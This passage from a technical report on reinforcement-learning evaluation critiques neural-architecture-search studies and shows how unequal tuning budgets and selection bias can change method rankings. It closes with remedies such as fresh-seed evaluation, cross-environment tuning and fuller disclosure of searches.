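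Miao and colleagues therefore also trained 100 random cells with Rainbow on Dodgeball and Maze. All 100 scored below both IMPALA-CNN and the searched cell. Training the supernet takes the equivalent of three runs, so they divide 100 by three and conclude that their search is about 30 times as efficient as random search. But in the Rainbow results, Dodgeball and Maze are the two games where their search had its largest leads over random search, at 0.64 and 0.23. On the other 14 games, random search averaged slightly more, 0.21 against 0.20 (original calculation). The thirtyfold figure therefore probably doesn't hold for Procgen in general.

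With SAC, searched networks also beat a four-layer convolutional network on several of the simpler DeepMind Control tasks. Miao and colleagues report no random search for these experiments, so the search space alone could explain the gain.

### Changing the network during training

An agent that can change its network as it learns may not need a separate search and a final training run. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, called NAS-DQN. Every 200 episodes, a controller records the current network's average return and picks one of 27 networks for the next 200. It makes some choices at random and otherwise favours networks that have scored well. The agent copies whatever weights fit into the new network and discards three quarters of its stored experience.

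Rahmani and colleagues compared NAS-DQN with three fixed networks and with a version that always picks its architecture at random. They report that NAS-DQN learned fastest and scored highest, and conclude that adapting the architecture is "not merely beneficial but necessary" for the best sample efficiency. Their evidence comes from three seeds on one pendulum task, in a simulator they wrote themselves.

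Comparing NAS-DQN with a random version was the right idea, but the results fit the conclusion badly. NAS-DQN reached the target return about ten times as fast as the random version. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, so even if the random version needed all of them, NAS-DQN needed about 200 on average. NAS-DQN first changes its network at about that point, and until then the two agents follow the same procedure. With three seeds, luck in the first network or starting weights would explain the difference in speed better than guided choices do.

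The controller also has little chance to guide the search. It makes nine changes before the end of training, and the probability of a random choice shrinks by only 5% each time. Rahmani and colleagues don't give the starting probability. If it is 1, the controller would guide fewer than two of the nine choices on average (original calculation). The scores it learns from are biased as well, since later networks inherit more training and will tend to score higher for that reason alone.

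According to one of the charts, the random version also beat the fixed networks substantially by the end of training. This suggests that the advantage comes from something the two changing agents share, such as the partly new weights or the smaller memory. Resets of this kind are known to help some agents. A comparison with a fixed network given the same resets would have tested this. So would a comparison with the best of the 27 fixed networks, which could be found with only 81 short runs, three seeds for each network.

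Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, start from a short list of complete agents, each with its own network. Before every episode, a selector picks one agent, which plays the episode and learns from it. The selector is an existing algorithm, D³RB, and it works with regret, the return an agent has missed compared with the best possible policy. For agent $i$ after $n_i$ episodes, the regret coefficient is

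$$d_i = \frac{\text{regret}_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The selector can't observe the regret, so it starts with a low estimate $\hat d_i$ for every agent and always picks the agent with the smallest $\hat d_i\sqrt{n_i}$. If an agent's average return falls further behind the best agent's than its estimate allows, the selector doubles the estimate and picks that agent less often. In the long run, each agent's share of the episodes is roughly proportional to $1/d_i^2$, so an agent with half the coefficient of another gets about four times as many episodes.

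They tested this with DQN on four Atari games, using three networks and three seeds. The selector's returns came close to those of the best network trained alone. The best network's share of the episodes ranged from 41% on Ms. Pac-Man, where the second-best network had 40%, to 58% on Pong. An even split would give each network 33%.

The selector can therefore limit the damage from a poor network without a separate round of tuning. But it chooses from a list that people wrote, and on this list one network failed in nearly every game. The experiment doesn't include a selector that gives all three networks equal time, so it is unclear how much the adaptive allocation helps. Afshar and Pacchiano compare D³RB with five other selectors only for choosing PPO's step size (its learning rate). In that comparison, UCB, a standard method, led early and then stalled because it stayed with a step size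 that was best only at the start. Any search that judges networks on short runs could make the same mistake. D³RB's guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of agents, which Afshar and Pacchiano acknowledge is a barrier to using it on long lists.

### What six papers disclose about their searches

To judge how much of a new network's lead is due to selection, a reader needs to know how many designs the researchers tried, on which tasks, with how much compute, and whether competing networks had the same opportunity for tuning. The table gives this information for the six most relevant papers that propose a network or a search method. Run counts and GPU-hours in the SimbaV2 and V-Simba rows are this report's own calculations.

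| Paper | Designs tried | Tasks for design tests | Also in the reported benchmark? | Compute for the search | Comparable search for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBa, Lee and colleagues | 12 architectures, plus other input normalizations and sizes | 7 dog and humanoid tasks | Yes, 7 of 51 | Not stated | No: published results or recommended settings |
| BRO, Nauman and colleagues | 3 network types, 5 critic sizes, 5 replay ratios, several algorithmic changes | 10 tasks | Yes, at least the dog tasks | More than 15,000 trained agents | Rival networks: several sizes. TD-MPC2: no, published scores |
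| SimbaV2, Lee and colleagues | Variants with one element removed or replaced | All 57 tasks | Yes, all | 171 runs per variant | No: published results or official code |
| V-Simba, Kim and colleagues | 7 variants, plus 3 older networks on one task | All 29 tasks; those used during development not stated | Yes, all | Total not stated; about 2,900 GPU-hours for the 7 variants | No: published results or official code |
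| Differentiable search, Miao and colleagues | Spaces of 300,000 and 400 billion cells; 100 random cells on two games | 16 Procgen games and several control tasks | Yes | 1.5 or 2.5 GPU-days per Procgen supernet | Random search: yes, with PPO. Manual network: no |
| NAS-DQN, Rahmani and colleagues | Up to 10 of 27 networks per run | One pendulum task | Yes, the same task | No separate search; training times only in a chart | Random choice: yes. Fixed networks: no |

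The second column probably understates the extent of the searches done by hand. The SimBa and V-Simba papers compare the finished network with older networks and with variants of itself, but don't list the designs the researchers dropped. For example, Kim and colleagues mention that less compute-intensive convolutions and pooling made no meaningful difference to learning, but they don't say how many replacements they tried. The BRO paper's count of trained agents is more informative because it includes the experiments that led to the design.

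All six papers tested designs on tasks that also count towards the reported result. How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose 12 designs are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The one with the highest score will then look about 0.05 better than it is. That error is as large as most of the differences in V-Simba's ablation table, but it is less than a tenth of SimBa's gain for SAC on the dog and humanoid tasks, so selection can't explain that gain.

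SimBa also has something close to a fresh test, since 44 of its 51 benchmark tasks were not used in the design tests. SAC improved on all three groups of these tasks. However, the agent uses the lower of two critics' estimates only on HumanoidBench, which suggests that results from that benchmark influenced at least one setting.

The choice of benchmark tasks can also favour a method. Nauman and colleagues chose the 40 tasks for BRO by looking for the largest gaps to the best possible score in the evaluations published with TD-MPC2. This is reasonable, because tasks that every agent solves are no use for comparing agents. But they compared BRO with TD-MPC2's scores from the same publication. If they measured the gaps from TD-MPC2's own scores, they favoured tasks where its runs happened to go badly, whereas BRO's runs were new and played no part in the selection. BRO leads TD-MPC2 by about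 0.1 on the full benchmark, so this bias probably explains only part of the lead, but rerunning TD-MPC2 on the chosen tasks would have removed the bias.

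## When a ranking reflects tuning effort, and how to prevent it

In most papers that propose a network, the new design gets more tuning than its rivals. Trying more settings raises a method's best score even if its learning rule is no better, so a ranking can reflect differences in tuning. Anyone with all the scores from a sweep can calculate how large this effect is.

### The expected best of n configurations

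Sort the scores of a sweep's $N$ configurations from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$. An experimenter with a smaller budget tries only $n$ of them, chosen at random, and keeps the best. That best score is $v_i$ if the draw contains configuration $i$ and the other $n-1$ configurations all rank below it. This happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible draws, so the expected best score is

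$$B(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_i$$

If four configurations score 20, 40, 60 and 100, there are six possible pairs. The best score is 40 in one pair, 60 in two and 100 in three, so the average best score from two tries, $B(2)$, is about 77. One try gives 55 on average, and trying all four always gives 100.

For a large sweep the calculation is simpler. If a share $p$ of the configurations are good, $n$ random tries miss all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Take two invented methods. Method A scores 90 in 10% of its configurations and 40 in the rest, while method B scores 60 with any settings. A's expected best is then $90 - 50 \times 0.9^n$:

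| Configurations tried | A's expected best | B's expected best | Chance that A's best beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 60 | 10% |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60 | 34% |
| 5 | 60.5 | 60 | 41% |
| 10 | 72.6 | 60 | 65% |
| 20 | 83.9 | 60 | 88% |

B has the higher expected score with up to four tries, and A with five or more. A paper that uses four tries and one that uses ten could therefore rank A and B differently without an error in either. With five tries, A still loses 59% of the time, and it needs seven to win more often than not.

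Unequal tuning budgets can make identical methods score differently. If one team tunes method A with 20 tries and another tunes it with two, their expected best scores are 83.9 and 49.5.

Adding the network to one method's search has the same effect. Suppose A and B share a learning rule. B always uses the standard network and scores 60. A's search also covers the network, and one network in ten scores 90 while the others score 40. With five or more tries, A's best score averages above 60, so A looks like the better algorithm. The 90 is a real score, and that network is the right choice for anyone who wants a working agent. But if a results table lists only "A" and "B", the gain appears to come from the learning rule, even though B would also get it from the same search.

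A larger search space can also make a good network harder to find. If the good network works with only one learning rate in five, 2% of A's configurations are good, and A needs 26 tries to overtake B. An experimenter who adds architecture to the search without increasing the number of tries may wrongly conclude that architecture doesn't help.

### Budget curves for SAC's critic

Kleuker and colleagues plot expected-best curves for SAC, its six critic variants and the reference algorithms. They first average each configuration's score over all tasks in a group, so the curves show the best score to expect from trying $n$ configurations when the same one must be used for the whole group. They test 64 configurations of most methods, with three or five seeds per configuration.

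On the seven continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R ranks first and SAC-λ second at every tuning budget, so their order and their lead over ordinary SAC don't depend on how much tuning they get. SAC-λ-R trains its critic on targets that combine rewards over many steps of stored experience. SAC-λ does much the same with fresh experience, while ordinary SAC uses one-step targets.

On the seven discrete tasks, SAC and four of the variants, including SAC-λ-R, overlap almost completely, while SAC-λ stays below them. PQN, a relative of DQN that learns from many parallel environments instead of stored experience, gains the most from extra tuning tries. SAC-λ beats SAC on one group of tasks and loses to it on the other, so their order depends more on the choice of tasks than on the tuning budget.

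The amount of tuning can still affect a method's rank on individual tasks. With each method at its best configuration, SAC-λ-R never ranks below fourth. But Kleuker and colleagues also approximate light tuning by taking the interquartile mean over all configurations, and by that measure SAC-λ-R ranks seventh on MountainCar.

Luck also has some effect on the curves, because they use the best *measured* score, but averaging over seven tasks and several seeds should keep this effect small. Kleuker and colleagues kept the network size fixed, so the ranking might still change if the network were chosen separately for each method.

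### A heavier search

A much heavier search can reverse some rankings, as *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows. A language model rewrites parts of a working agent's code: how it processes observations, computes the critic's targets and loss, updates the policy, and handles rewards and exploration. The search does not change the size of the networks. For SAC on a locomotion task, it considers about 230 candidate programs. Most get a short trial with one seed, and five finalists get full training with three seeds.

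Li and colleagues ran the SAC search on nine locomotion tasks from two starting points, their own implementation and a generally stronger open-source one. The median improvement was 20% over their own code (this report's calculation for the same nine tasks) and 2.6% over the open-source code, so the same search looked almost eight times as effective with the weaker baseline.

The two starting programs differed in return by 23.4% on average, and the two final programs by 13.1%. Li and colleagues write that the order stayed the same on only four of the nine tasks, but their results table shows the same order on six. On two of the other three tasks, the new leader is ahead by less than 2%. The only large reversal is on Walker2d, where their own code went from 17% behind to 16% ahead. On all four tasks where one program started about 30% or more ahead, it stayed ahead.

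They also ran the search for PPO, which makes it possible to compare two algorithms with and without it. These are average returns over three seeds, starting from their own code:

| Task | SAC, before | SAC, after | PPO, before | PPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2475 | 2781 | 1920 | 3526 |
| HalfCheetah | 5094 | 9054 | 1724 | 4234 |
| Ant | 3733 | 3786 | 776 | 2789 |
| Walker2d | 3883 | 5430 | 4023 | 4440 |
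| Humanoid | 4999 | 5281 | 607 | 809 |

Before any search, SAC leads PPO on four of the five tasks. A paper that searched only for a better SAC would report SAC ahead on all five, while one that searched only for a better PPO would report PPO ahead on two. When the search covers both methods, SAC again leads on four, but PPO's one win moves from Walker2d to Hopper. Both of these PPO wins are uncertain, because its lead on Walker2d before the search is only 140 points and SAC's final returns on Hopper vary widely between seeds. SAC leads on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid whichever method the search is used on, so tuning effort can't explain every gap.

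### Choosing and reporting on the same runs

A larger search raises the reported score for two reasons. It may find a configuration that really is better, and it gives luck more chances. The second effect is selection bias. In their 2023 guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues express it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar G_h\Big] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big]$$

where $\bar G_h$ is the measured average return of configuration $h$. The left side is what an experimenter reports on average after picking the highest measured score, and the right side is what the best configuration really achieves.

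The bias grows with the number of configurations tried. If all configurations are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 will look about 8 points too good on average, and the best of 100 about 12.5. Running four times as many seeds per configuration would halve both figures.

The bias is worse when runs either succeed or fail. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm must pick up an object and place it at a target. The starting program had an average return of 6.8 and the chosen program 964.7, which they report as a 141-fold gain. But the chosen program's three runs returned 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9, so the gain comes from one run.

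Luck alone could produce such a result. If the search changed nothing and every run had a 10% chance of success, the starting program would fail on all three seeds 73% of the time, and at least one of the five finalists' 15 runs would succeed 79% of the time. Li and colleagues choose the winner by its three-seed average and appear to report that same average. Testing the winner on new seeds would give a better estimate of how often it succeeds.

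Some evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that the bias from tuning on test data often does little harm to rankings. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers. They picked the best of 30 configurations for each architecture, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise. Rankings barely changed when all the models had the same advantage.

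This is reassuring only for comparisons that treat every method alike. Fregonara and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on the test data with one tuned on validation data. Reinforcement-learning papers often do the equivalent by putting a new method's best score next to a competing method's score from another paper. Scores also vary much more between seeds in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. If one method's scores vary more than another's, picking the best result inflates its score more, even when both have the same number of tries.

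### What to hold equal

Researchers disagree about what to hold equal in a fair comparison. One option is to compare each method at its best. One reason to do so, given in Patterson and colleagues' guide, is that if a method performs poorly even after extensive tuning, the problem probably lies with the method. Comparing methods this way also lets researchers assess a new method before anyone knows good settings for it.

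Nobody knows when a method has reached its best, and developers know their own method better than its rivals. SimPLe, for example, initially seemed to outperform Rainbow on Atari 100k, but according to Castro, later work showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. Patterson and colleagues recommend spending extra effort on the baselines and testing them on tasks where the baselines' own developers got good results.

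Tuning every baseline equally doesn't help if one is missing from the comparison. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) tested the 2016 dueling network, which later papers on Atari 100k had left out. Those papers used newer baselines that did better in long training runs, on the assumption that they would also do better in short ones. The dueling network scored 15% higher than one implementation of the Atari version of DrQ and 11% lower than another. DrQ's original paper had reported an 82% gain, although DrQ uses the dueling network. The ranking therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the tuning budget.

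Giving every method the same tuning budget removes the most obvious advantage that extra tuning can provide. Patterson and colleagues treat testing an equal number of configurations per method as the minimum. For example, if one method has a single setting tested at six values, a method with two settings might be tested at three values of one and two of the other, for six configurations in total. A more thorough option is a budget curve, which shows the result at every number of configurations tried.

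But giving each method the same number of tuning tries doesn't guarantee equal effort, because the search ranges already reflect earlier experiments. Li and colleagues tuned PPO with the same search procedure as SAC, using budgets and settings carried over from SAC, and they acknowledge that this probably held PPO back. Larger networks also take longer to train, so giving each network 20 tries can be a very different comparison from giving each 20 GPU-hours.

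If all methods share one network, their scores can't differ because of the choice of network alone, but they can still differ because that network suits some methods better than others. For example, MPO beat SAC on Ant when each used its own network, but lost when both used MPO's. Patterson and colleagues suggest fixing one method's network and testing the other method with several network sizes. If that takes too much compute, they suggest giving the new method the smaller network, so that any win is a lower bound on its improvement. This assumes that a smaller network lowers a method's score, but AWR did much better with a smaller one.

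Using one configuration for all tasks shows how well a method works for people who can't tune it for each new problem. Kleuker and colleagues measured something close to this by choosing a configuration on all tasks but one and testing it on the task left out. On the continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R kept about 75% of its best score, while PPO lost more than half. But a shared configuration can hide what a method is capable of, as with CQL and the depth of its critic.

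The best way to compare learning rules is probably to give every method the same tuning budget and the same list of networks to search. Each method can then look for a network that suits it, instead of having to use one chosen for another method. For people who can't tune, a comparison using one shared configuration is more informative. Comparing each method at its best makes most sense for showing that a task can be solved at all.

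### Fresh seeds for the winner

Two-stage tuning removes the selection bias that comes from lucky seeds. The experimenter picks the best configuration from runs with a few seeds, then discards those scores and runs that configuration with many new seeds. The PPO configuration on Acrobot scored 71 on its tuning seed and a much worse 341 on new ones. With two-stage tuning, the experimenter would have reported the 341.

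Patterson and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point but note that it discards most of the computation and ignores the uncertainty about which configuration is best. An experimenter who picks the second-best configuration by mistake and runs it 100 times will get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. The method therefore tends to underestimate what a perfectly tuned agent could do.

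Repeating the whole tuning process with new seeds would show how much the result depends on the choice of configuration. With 50 configurations and 10 seeds, 100 repetitions would take 50,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a method that needs only the first 500. For each configuration, it draws a sample of 10 from the 10 existing runs with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then averages each configuration's sample, keeps the highest of these averages, and repeats the procedure many times.

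This resampling shows how much the best score varies, but as described, it scores each winner on the same draw that selected it, so the scores are still biased upward. Scoring each winner on the runs left out of its draw would avoid this bias.

Evaluating on fresh seeds doesn't correct for unequal tuning effort. If one method had 200 tuning tries and the other had two, two-stage tuning will accurately measure the gap between them, but more tuning of the second method might close it.

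### One configuration across all tasks

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, combine fresh seeds with a shared configuration. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Put the scores on a common scale.
3. Pick the configuration with the highest average over all tasks.
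4. Run it on every task with many new seeds.

To put returns on the common scale, they pool the runs of all methods and configurations on a task and replace each return with the share of the pool it beats. These scores depend on which methods and configurations are in the pool, so they aren't comparable between papers.

To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, with 250 seeds for every configuration. They treated these results as the truth and drew smaller samples from them to simulate 10,000 papers. With three seeds and separate tuning for each task, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World, a grid world with a cliff to avoid. With 30 seeds, the ranking on Acrobot was still wrong in 22%.

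Tuning on all six tasks together with three seeds, then running the chosen configuration with 250 new seeds, gave the correct overall order in every simulated paper. This took about 1,762 CPU-hours, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten seeds. The error rates of the two procedures aren't directly comparable, because the rate for separate tuning is based on the order on a single task and the rate for joint tuning is based on the order on the average of six. Joint tuning also gave less consistent results on single tasks.

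Tuning on only some of the tasks worked badly. Each simulated paper involved tuning on two randomly chosen tasks with three seeds, then testing on all six. Only about 40% had the four algorithms in the correct order, compared with 4% for random guessing. Most mistakes were in the order of the top two, which are closely related. These two remained hard to tell apart even with four tuning tasks and 100 seeds, so more seeds can't fully make up for too few tasks.

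In the correct order, the top two algorithms use tile coding and the bottom two use neural networks. Tile coding divides the observations into overlapping grids and learns a linear function of the cells. Architecture isn't the only difference between the pairs. The tile-coding agents also learned without stored experience, and they had 72 configurations each while the others had 48, which is an unequal budget by the standard of the 2023 guide.

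Requiring one configuration for every task can badly hurt an algorithm's results. DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different loss, looked reliable when each task had its own settings, but with shared settings it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that a team can still gain an advantage by tuning its own method for several rounds.

### Separate tasks for tuning and evaluation

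Castro recommends tuning on one set of tasks and comparing methods only on another. The original proposal for the Atari benchmark was similar, with five games for tuning, but the practice has become less common. A configuration or network may fit the games its designers used and do worse on others. Separate tasks prevent this error, which is different from the one that fresh seeds prevent.

The simulated papers show the risk in this advice, which is that a configuration chosen on only a few tasks may work on those and fail on others. The 2023 guide notes that researchers know little about how to pick tasks for tuning. The evaluation set needs to be broad too, because Castro found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games. He also prefers results for each game to a single average, whereas the cross-environment benchmark relies on averaging for its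 reliability.

As a compromise, Kleuker and colleagues hold out each task in turn and tune on all the others, which keeps the tuning set large. This test needs no extra training once a sweep has covered every task. However, it can't protect against earlier design choices, such as a network developed on the same tasks.

The table compares the number of runs these remedies require for one method with 36 configurations and 28 tasks (original calculation). The cross-environment row matches the runs that Patterson and colleagues made for each of two versions of DDPG. The seed counts in the other rows are examples.

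| Procedure | Tuning runs | Evaluation runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration per task, 3 seeds, same runs reported | 3,024 | 0 | 3,024 |
| Two-stage tuning per task, 10 seeds, then 30 new seeds | 10,080 | 840 | 10,920 |
| Cross-environment benchmark, 3 seeds, then 30 new seeds | 3,024 | 840 | 3,864 |
| Tuning on 5 tasks with 10 seeds, evaluation on 23 with 30 new seeds | 1,800 | 690 | 2,490 |

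Including a choice of three networks in the search triples the tuning runs in every row and leaves the evaluation runs unchanged. Tuning on separate tasks takes the fewest runs here only because there are so few tuning tasks, which also makes this approach unreliable. Comparing several methods multiplies every total by the number of methods, because each one needs the same tuning and evaluation. Copying scores from other papers avoids the extra runs, but those scores usually come from a different tuning procedure.

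### What a paper should disclose

A reader can judge how far a ranking reflects tuning if the paper gives:

- the networks and other settings in each method's search, and where the ranges came from
- the number of configurations and the compute each method received, including designs that the researchers tried by hand and dropped
- the tasks and seeds used for tuning, and those used for the reported scores
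- the rule for choosing the winner, and whether it chose one configuration per task or one for all
- the source of each rival's score, with the code version and whether anyone retuned it
- the discount factor, the length of training and the environment options
- the score of every configuration and seed on every task, from which readers can draw the budget curves themselves
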